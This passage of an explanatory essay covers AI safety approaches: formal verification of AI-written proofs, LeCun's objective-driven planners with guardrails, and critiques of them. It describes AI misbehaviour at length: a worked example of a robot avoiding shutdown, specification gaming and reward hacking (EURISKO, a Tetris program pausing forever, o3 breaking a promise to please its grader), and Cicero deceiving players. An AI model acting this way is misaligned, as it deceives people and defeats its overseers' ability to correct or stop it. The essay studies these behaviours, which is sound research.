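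Their examples show that some specifications are much harder to write than others. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is roughly that both versions must do the same thing. For a household robot, it includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is not yet a formal requirement. They suggest starting with easier cases, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or period. These would mainly limit misuse. Even then, a synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a list could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

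Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using formal verification as one of a varied set of methods, but thinks many papers substantially exaggerate what it can achieve. Some advocates accept that its limited use so far is evidence of real obstacles, but expect its use to grow because attackers will become more powerful and AI will take over more of the mathematical work.

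### Proofs written by AI

The second of those predictions has largely come true for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. The project turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. An input of that size contains about 512 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many to test.

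The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Few organisations could have paid people to write the proofs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

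These are strong results about a narrow property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points to the libraries and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library for reading calendar files could put every appointment on the wrong day and still meet that specification. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. This comes closer to proving that the program does its job, and it was possible because the standard already existed.

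The proofs also rely on models of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Because the proof is about the compiled program, users don't have to trust the compiler. The work combined leading AI models with expert guidance.

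### The statement and the proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. As with AlphaProof's Olympiad problems, the formal statement can still fail to match the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is 3 or more. The two lines look right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so Lean accepts as meaningful a statement that is false.

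Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, but a true statement that isn't the intended theorem is harder to catch. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its new theorems. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

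Experts can usually compare a short formal statement with the original, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding just the statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena reports no known claim by anyone to have checked them all carefully. Fermat's Last Theorem has a simpler statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that after Claude formalised the proof, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Lean's standard mathematical library.

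Software has no standard library of what programs are meant to do, against which a specification could be checked. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to writing models and specifications. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but much of their evidence comes from other researchers. When one team asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a program that stores data across several computers, Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

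In another test, researchers gave a translation program the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program's formal version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition never holds. That makes the formal statement trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for completed proofs can also earn the reward by weakening the statement. Even a perfect proof checker can't detect this behavior, which is called specification gaming.

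### The AI or its output?

Claude is a neural network that nobody verified. The proofs about the 123 libraries would be just as valid if a person had written them or a program had produced them by chance. The guarantee applies to each library, relative to its specification and the model of the processor. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic" about how developers build the core AI.

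This weakens the argument for replacing neural networks with neurosymbolic designs, at least where a computer can check the AI's output, but it supports adding symbolic checkers to neural networks, as in AlphaProof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a further step, in which an automated tool studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that used the same method. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Again the proof was about the program, which could then replace the network. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and nobody has done the same for a network that recognises people.

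The design of the whole system matters more when an AI keeps acting. Engineers can check a software library once, before anyone uses it, and they don't need the model that wrote it afterwards. The hospital robot makes new decisions all day. The shield protects patients only if every command from the network to the motors passes through it and its world model is still accurate for the corridor the robot is in at that moment. A hybrid design can provide the shield and route every command through it. Engineers could route a chatbot's advice through a shield in the same way, but they have no formal specification of harmless advice for the shield to enforce.

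A proof checker doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the proof, so people can use it to check proofs from an AI they distrust. They do have to trust the checker and the computer that runs it, and Lean recently had a bug that affected the soundness of its proofs. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the 13 million lines of code behind Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated them in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete all the files on his machine.

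## Can written goals and limits control what it does?

A shield blocks forbidden actions but leaves the system's aims to training. Yann LeCun wants people to write the aims as well. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the ones that best meet a stated objective. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) says such systems will be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

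Fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model more likely to give good answers. LeCun thinks it can't make these models controllable, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and any token can take the answer off course. He argues that the chance of a correct answer therefore shrinks exponentially with its length, as it did with moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but current models often check and revise their work. It also covers only mistakes, and an agent can pursue a bad aim without making any.

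LeCun also complains that almost no agents built on language models can predict the outcome of their actions. He told an audience at Brown University that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", according to the university's report, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### Searching for the cheapest plan

Suppose the hospital robot has to take medicine to room 12. In LeCun's design, a perception module turns its camera images into a summary of the current situation, called a state. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a series of movements, and the world model predicts the state after each one. A cost module scores each predicted state, with higher scores for worse states. The planner keeps adjusting the movements until the total score is low. The robot carries out only the first movement or two before it looks again and makes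 a new plan. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's main change is to learn the world model and part of the cost from data.

The 2024 slides divide the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the robot is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which measure kinds of harm. With one weight for each guardrail, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

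task cost of the final state + the sum, over every step t and guardrail i, of wᵢ × Gᵢ(ŝₜ)

Here ŝₜ is the state that the world model predicts after t steps, Gᵢ is the harm that guardrail i assigns to that state, and wᵢ is the weight on that guardrail. The sum covers the whole journey, so it counts the collision if a robot knocks somebody over on its way to a safe parking place. Every term depends on predicted states because the planner has to choose actions before their real results are known.

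LeCun doesn't call this neurosymbolic. He treats reasoning as a search for combinations of actions that score well against the system's goals, not as logic. The planner can still use classical methods such as tree search when the choices are discrete, like turning left or right at a fork.

### A patient in the corridor

A patient with a walking frame is blocking most of the corridor. In plan A, the robot waits until the patient has gone, with a task cost of 10 for the delay and a guardrail cost of 0. In plan B, it squeezes past, with a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 0.5.

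| Weight on harm | Harm predicted for plan B | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 | B |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | A |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | B |

With a weight of 10, the robot squeezes past the patient even though its world model predicts the harm correctly. With a weight of 20, it waits. In the last row, the weight is still 20 and the real harm still 0.5, but the world model underestimates the harm, so the robot squeezes past again.

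The robot chooses Plan B whenever the weight times the predicted harm is less than 8. With a weight of 1,000, it would wait unless the predicted harm was below 0.008, so only a very large underestimate of the harm could lead it to choose Plan B by mistake. But at that weight, a predicted harm of 0.01 counts as much as the whole delay, and the robot might not move whenever anyone was in sight. The designers have to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given amount of harm, and changing the weight doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

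The world model can also predict several outcomes, and in LeCun's slides the planner can prepare for either the average or the worst. Suppose plan B causes no harm nine times in ten and a harm of 5 the other time, which averages 0.5. With a weight of 10 on harm, a planner that uses the average still chooses B, while one that assumes the worst gives B a cost of 52 and waits. Planning for the worst is more cautious, but it only covers outcomes the world model predicts.

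### Penalties and hard limits

A designer could instead forbid any plan with a predicted harm above 0.2. That would rule out Plan B whatever the weight and however long the delay. With a weighted penalty, an urgent enough task can outweigh the harm. If the penalty for waiting were 100 instead of 10, the robot would squeeze past even at a weight of 20. A hospital might want that when the medicine is for a cardiac arrest, but a hard limit would prevent it. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline similarly included no guidance on when to break it.

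LeCun's descriptions of guardrails fit both hard limits and weighted costs. In the slides of his Brown lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", which suggests hard limits. The 2022 paper adds up weighted costs, and Meta AI's summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, counts breaking a hard-coded constraint as one form of "discomfort", alongside damage to the agent. The difference affects what he can promise because, as Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Shield*, replacing a hard limit with a finite penalty removes the guarantee that the planner will respect it.

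A hard limit doesn't solve the prediction problem either. If the world model predicts a harm of 0.1 for plan B, the plan passes the 0.2 limit regardless of how much harm it would actually cause.

### When the guardrails apply

LeCun wants the basic costs to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can turn the agent towards bad behaviour. This would stop an intruder from deleting a guardrail, but it would also stop a supervisor from correcting a bad one while the robot was in use. However, a module called the configurator adjusts the weights on these costs so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect even if its formula is unchanged. LeCun recognises the risk and suggests allowing only simple adjustments. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, and leaves open how it would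 learn to divide a task into subgoals.

Planning is slow, and the agent can plan only one complex task at a time, so LeCun proposes training a second network, called a policy, to imitate the planner's choices. The policy chooses an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the costs. The guardrails would shape the policy's training but would not check the robot's movements, so designers who wanted a guarantee would need a separate safeguard, such as a shield.

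### Searching for mistakes in the world model

A planner makes errors like the underestimate in the corridor example more likely to matter, because it compares many plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. A plan's predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the world model is wrong about it. Searching more plans turns up more of both kinds.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a planner of the type LeCun advocates. The planner steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, using a fixed world model. From each of 720 saved situations, the researchers let the planner improve its actions for up to 90 rounds, then carried out the actions and compared the real result with the prediction. The first ten rounds reduced the real distance to the goal from 25.3 to 23.0 on the model's internal scale. After 90 rounds, the real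 distance had risen slightly to 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the real and predicted distances had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

The same world model was better at comparing plans that the planner had not optimised against it. It picked the best of eight recorded movement sequences 27% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected from chance, but picked the best of eight results from the planner's own long searches 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another network to propose plausible plans and used the world model mainly to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals, with no further optimisation, reduced the real distance to 20.2.

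This experiment measured progress towards a goal, not harm, but a guardrail calculated from the same predictions could have the same kind of error. The remedy also has a drawback for an agent meant to handle new situations, because the proposals resemble what the robot has done before. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in planners that rely on learned predictions, though it doesn't claim that every optimised plan falls outside the data the model learned from.

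Theory gives a partial guarantee. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best available plan, for world models that predict summaries of future states instead of every pixel. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which is much slower than the exponential decay LeCun attributes to language models. But for a single step, the limit depends on the action whose result the model predicts worst, so good average accuracy is not enough. The proof also assumes that the current observation and the action fully determine what happens next, which isn't true in a corridor full of people.

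Leaving detail out of a world model creates another risk, because a detail may be irrelevant to the task and still matter for safety. LeCun counts it as an advantage that his preferred world models can ignore irrelevant details. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that predicts only rewards can treat two situations as equivalent even when they differ in the one fact needed to choose safely. Their example is a robot approaching an obstacle that has gone out of view. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, the planner takes that path, and the robot may not have time to stop.

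### Who writes the kindness module?

Even if the system's predictions were perfect, its designers would still have to decide what to put in the cost module. LeCun's paper suggests basic drives, such as avoiding pain, keeping the battery charged and satisfying curiosity, and social ones, such as enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) replies that the social drives are the difficult part and that the paper covers them in a few sentence fragments. He also expects several of the other drives to give a capable planner reasons to seek power.

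Byrnes tries to fill in the missing design. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is praising the robot, whether people nearby are joyful and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, so that they praise and thank it deliriously. The network might give this scene top ratings for company, joy and praise, and record no pain.

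He doesn't claim that an AI would necessarily do this. He argues that the rating network has to rate scenes unlike any in its training data, and that the planner searches for the scenes with the best ratings. The critic, the learned part that estimates future costs, has the same problem with unfamiliar plans. So the objective people thought they had written down depends on what a trained network has learned to rate as joy, just as the robot's rule depends on "person present".

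One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal variables, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the rating network with unfamiliar scenes, but saw two new difficulties. People would have to label variables that they may not be able to interpret. The world model would also keep learning while the cost module stayed fixed, so if the variable that meant "person in pain" gradually came to mean something else, the cost module would start measuring that instead.

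Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since some mechanism in human brains makes most people care about others. He objects mainly to the order of work. If researchers finish the planner first, they could know how to build capable, indifferent agents before anyone knows how to build kind ones.

Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, proposed a fix in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). He would add an "Altruism Controller" that records how much social and self-interested costs usually contribute to each kind of plan. For example, saving power might normally matter most when the agent plans a single arm movement, but people's happiness should matter most when it plans a day. If self-interest influenced a day's plan much more than usual, the controller would make the agent reconsider. Leventov would also train separate critics to judge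 whether plans show sound ethics, science and reasoning.

The controller could detect an agent that was neglecting its social costs, but it would probably miss the heroin plan, which scores so well on those costs that it would look unusually altruistic. Leventov acknowledges that his design is not provably safe and that a robot that can tamper with itself could tamper with any module, including the immutable one. He also notes that people disagree about ethics, so there is no agreed standard for training the critics. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions counted.

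### Safety as engineering

Ivan Vendrov is more hopeful about what engineers could do with the finished system. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), he argues that explicit planning makes an agent easier to inspect. If researchers can interpret the world model's states, they can read a plan before the agent carries it out and reject any plan that leads to a catastrophe. Safety work would then resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can understand and debug each component but need enormous amounts of testing to learn how they interact. LeCun makes a similar comparison with aircraft, crediting their safety to careful engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

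Byrnes accepts part of this. He says that even if the world model and the critic are each a mess of a trillion unreadable numbers, it helps to know where each is stored and what it does. An engineer can then study how the system judges plans without first separating that from what the system knows.

One of Vendrov's conditions is that the modules keep their roles. If developers train the whole system together, the world model might start to influence decisions in ways nobody intended. A powerful agent might also learn how the safety checks work and avoid them. He expects most of the properties that matter for safety to emerge from interactions between the parts, so designers could not predict them from the architecture. Testing is also expensive. He cites a rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.999% would cost about 1,000 times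 as much. He concludes that safety would depend heavily on whether every developer paid for the checks.

Inspecting a plan also can't reveal a harm that the world model doesn't predict. A supervisor who read the plan in the last row of the table would see a predicted harm of 0.1 and might well approve it.

### Gaming an objective without a neural network

LeCun prefers writing an objective for an agent over programming each behaviour, because the agent can then adapt when conditions change. That freedom to adapt also allows specification gaming, in which a program, whether or not it uses deep learning, satisfies its objective as written but in a way its designers did not want.

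Doug Lenat found an early case in EURISKO, a symbolic program he developed before Cyc. EURISKO used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to make discoveries and to invent new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Being able to read the rule helped Lenat explain the high score once he had noticed it, but did not prevent the problem. Heuristics could change any of the program's code, including a safeguard, so he eventually blocked them from changing a small part of it.

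LeCun's immutable cost module would provide similar protection. It would stop an agent from rewriting its own scoring, but not from scoring well in unwanted ways.

In 2013, the computer scientist Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games by analysing a recording of a person playing. It identified values in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score, and searched for button presses that would raise them. It used no neural network. In Tetris, where falling blocks pile up until the player clears them, it stacked the blocks badly. Just before the pile reached the top, it paused the game and left it paused, so it never lost.

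Murphy's program tried out possible futures by running the game itself, so its world model was essentially perfect. It failed because its goal, making numbers in memory rise, was a poor substitute for playing well. The maze experiment had the opposite problem, with the right goal but wrong predictions.

### Limits that machines can check

Writing the objective in formal logic would make it more precise, but people would still have to decide what to include. Suppose the hospital gives its robot the rule "never hurt a patient". The rule forbids injections, so somebody adds an exception for treatment the patient has agreed to. An unconscious patient can't agree, so the rule needs another exception for emergencies, and then a definition of an emergency. Leventov raises similar questions about the goal of making people happy, such as how many people have to be happy and whether it matters if other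 creatures suffer along the way.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of the guardrails LeCun has in mind. Some are broad, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and others are narrow, such as "Don't run people over" and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Subservience to humans would not by itself stop the robot from obeying the thief who orders it to carry medicines out of the building, because he is human too. To refuse him, the robot would need information about who may give which orders.

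The narrow rules are much easier to turn into limits that a machine can check. An engineer could require the robot to stay below walking pace within two metres of any obstacle. Its sensors measure speed and distance directly, anyone can check the log afterwards, and the robot can usually stop safely when it is unsure. The limit applies to trolleys and walls as well as people, so the robot doesn't have to recognise a person to follow it. It would prevent some accidents, but it would not stop the thief or make the robot accept being switched off.

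Kim and colleagues tested limits of this kind on simulated vehicles that park using camera images. The vehicles had to avoid obstacles, stay inside the parking area and, if they were towing a trailer, avoid jackknifing. The researchers kept a world model fixed and trained two more networks, one to convert its predictions into positions and one to mark unsafe areas in the current image. They then compared predicted and actual movements on runs left out of training, and used the errors to set a safety margin around every predicted path. The planner could keep a manoeuvre only if every position within the margin met the limits and the vehicle could still stop safely.

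For the truck with a trailer, the shield cut unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero and raised successful parking from 60.4% to 82.3%. The full system broke no limits in 288 runs across three tasks, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

The margin works with a chosen probability for manoeuvres that resemble those used to set it. Kim and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't cover all the planner's candidates at once, and that it holds for the final plan only if that plan also resembles the earlier manoeuvres. A planner that selects plans exploiting the world model's mistakes could break this condition. The method also assumes that unsafe areas stay still while the vehicle moves, which is reasonable for walls and parked cars but not for a patient with a walking frame.

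## Would explicit goals and planning make it more dangerous?

LeCun's planner searches for the actions that best meet an objective people have written. Some researchers think this would make his design more dangerous than a language model, which has no written objective and doesn't search for ways to meet one. They worry about even harmless-sounding objectives such as delivering medicine, because a capable planner's search might favor plans in which nobody switches it off, since those would deliver more.

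### Why a delivery robot might avoid its off switch

Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), long before he and Tegmark proposed provably safe systems. His example is a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nick Bostrom later defended a general version, the instrumental convergence thesis. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises it, a few goals help achieve almost any final goal, so all advanced AIs will pursue them. One is staying in operation, since an advanced AI is probably better placed than anything else to achieve its own goals.

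Suppose the hospital robot earns one point per delivery and no other points. If it drives past the ward desk, there is a 5% chance that a nurse will switch it off for good. It could avoid her by taking a service lift, but the detour would take as long as three deliveries. With 20 deliveries left, passing the desk loses it one delivery on average (5% of 20), so it drives past. With 1,000 left, passing the desk loses it 50, so it takes the lift. The two routes lose it the same number of deliveries when 60 are left, and above that it takes the lift. The robot avoids being switched off even though its calculation has no term for survival.

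To find this plan, the robot needs a world model that predicts what the nurse may do and a planner that considers the lift. A crude robot without these would drive past the desk. Better prediction and deeper search should reduce ordinary mistakes, but here they also let the robot escape control. The length of the task matters too, because a robot whose objective ended with the current trip would have little reason to avoid the nurse.

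*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, proves a version of the thesis for perfect planners in certain simplified environments. The main idea of the proof is to count options. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to four others. If an objective is equally likely to favour any of the five, there is a four in five chance that staying on is the best choice. The proof tells us less about any particular robot, because hospitals don't choose objectives at random and real planners are far from perfect.

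LeCun rejects the argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador say that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They argue that evolution gave that drive to some social animals, and that intelligence does not produce it "any more than horns do". In an online debate the same year, Stuart Russell replied that a machine can be dangerous without such a drive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only rather incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add terms to the objective when the machine behaved badly.

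The delivery robot has no ambition, as LeCun says, but it still avoids the nurse, as Russell says. Once somebody noticed the problem, a penalty for avoiding the desk would fix it. But an engineer who comes to change the objective also threatens the robot's future deliveries, so a capable enough planner would have the same reason to avoid the engineer. LeCun's answer works if the designers add the right terms to the objective before the robot can predict and prevent the change.

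### Imitation and reward

In the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict the next piece of human-written text. It may describe a robot that escapes its off switch, because stories contain such robots, but it doesn't rank possible futures by how well they achieve a goal. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects a later kind of AI to lack this advantage, and predicts that it will be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first.

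Byrnes calls the later kind "brain-like AGI". Its competence would come entirely from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to favour whatever earns reward. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation, which Byrnes calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A model that predicts the word a person would write next writes that word. People, by contrast, can predict behaviour without copying it, as when a nurse who has watched a colleague steal drugs expects another theft. Imitation gives a language model human vices as well as human kindness, whereas a reward-driven agent would care about people only if its reward function, or something else in its design, made it care. Byrnes had already argued against LeCun that nobody knows how to write the part that would do this.

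*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that the danger comes from a different kind of system than a language model, "more-or-less a type of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" agent. In its comparison, the two are both "AI" only in the way that a frogfish and a human are both animals. This is its reply to an imagined optimist who points out that almost no human or language model is a ruthless sociopath.

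LeCun's proposed agent is of this type, with an actor, a critic and a world model. If Byrnes is right, replacing language models with such agents could reduce errors but make AI harder to control. Nobody has built the systems he describes, so researchers can't yet test his forecast directly. He also thinks the problem is less intractable than Yudkowsky does.

Byrnes thinks some goals are more dangerous than others. In the discussion of his essay, he imagines an AI that wants a person to end up with power. It might lock them up somewhere safe, take control of everything itself, and hand over that control later. An AI that wants the person to hold power the whole time would have to leave them in charge, so it would presumably accept their corrections. Byrnes offers this as an illustration, not as a plan for building safe AI. Someone would still have to define "power" in a way the planner could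 not exploit.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero is an example of a planner using a language model to deal with people. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules don't require players to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Meta's system, Cicero. A network trained on people's games predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions while staying fairly close to how people play. The planner gave the language model two "intents": the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it would try to get the other player to make. The language model wrote a message to fit them. Other programs discarded messages that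 made no sense, contradicted the intents or seemed likely to weaken Cicero's position.

In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised it in *What Does Meta AI's Diplomacy-winning Cicero Mean for AI?* (2022). They thought it connected language with action more deeply than any earlier AI. They welcomed its built-in structure, some of which was neurosymbolic, such as the link between messages and symbolic descriptions of moves. They took Cicero as a sign that machine learning may be more valuable inside highly structured systems. But Cicero could play only Diplomacy, and they doubted that its design would transfer easily to other tasks.

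Cicero's makers also tried to make it honest. They trained its language model on a "truthful" part of the data so that its messages would match Cicero's planned moves, and described the result as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

*AI deception* (2024), by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, reports several occasions on which Cicero deceived or betrayed other players. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that England had been fooled. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

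Cicero's design explains how some of this could happen despite honest training. Its messages had to match its plan at the time of writing, but it could make a new plan before it moved, and its objective did not reward keeping a promise once a better move appeared. The filter that removed messages that would hurt its position could also stop it from warning an ally of an attack, since the warning would give away the advantage. Park and colleagues don't think a change of plan explains the North Sea case, which they call premeditated. Cicero probably mentioned a girlfriend because it was imitating people in online games, who make excuses like that, and the lie did not help its position on the board.

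Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and human players also lie. A planner that breaks promises in this game might keep them where breaking them would lower its score. Cicero also didn't try to avoid shutdown or take anything outside the game. But it does show that training the language part for honesty may fail to control a system whose planner optimizes a different objective. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between people and Cicero and concluded that it won mainly by strategy and was still worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

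Language models can also betray allies without a separate planner. When the technology company Every had leading models play Diplomacy against one another in 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely through deception. Claude Opus 4 was more reluctant to lie and accepted o3's offer of a shared draw, which the rules did not allow. These games were not a matched comparison with Cicero, but they make it hard to attribute Cicero's deception to its hybrid design alone.

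### Goals that people can read

One advantage of an explicit goal is that people can inspect it. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, makes this case for agents built around language models in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). He describes a language model joined to a memory and to software that tracks its goals and plans. The goals and many of the intermediate steps are written in English. Designers can include safety among the top-level goals, and another model can review each plan before the agent acts on it.

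In the hospital, an engineer could read the goal "make as many deliveries as possible" and change it to "finish today's deliveries, and stop whenever a member of staff asks". This would remove most of the robot's reason to take the lift. A reviewer that saw "use the service lift to avoid the nurse" in a plan could reject it. Similarly, Cicero's makers could use its intents to compare each message with the move the planner had chosen when the message was sent. They could see whether Cicero was lying or had changed its plan afterwards, which is much harder to tell with an end-to-end network.

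Herd's argument assumes that the written goal drives the agent. But the language model that interprets the goal also has dispositions from training, and a reviewer built from the same model may share them. The argument also assumes that the written plan is complete, but models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An explicit goal is easier to trust in a conventional planner, which calculates its choices from the written score, than in a language model, which only receives the goal as text.

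### Neural networks that seek reward

Goal-driven planners and goal-free language models now differ less than they did, because developers train language models heavily by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Networks can also learn something like planning without anyone designing a planner. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* found "structured, planning-like behavior" in agents that had no explicit world model or memory module. This gives some support to explicit planners, because training is less likely to produce a hidden planner elsewhere in the network if the system already has a good one.

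The best evidence that language models acquire aims from reinforcement learning comes from a study of reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it thinks will earn reward from its grader, which is whatever scores its output. In an example from a test of OpenAI's o3, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

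Such cases are usually much harder to spot. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to please its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers generated fictional memos, articles and papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks whatever the consequences while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

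Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and got a programming task that they could finish only by using it. The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
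|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It became honest when it believed honesty would earn reward, even though it also believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. On 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences among users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less.

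Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

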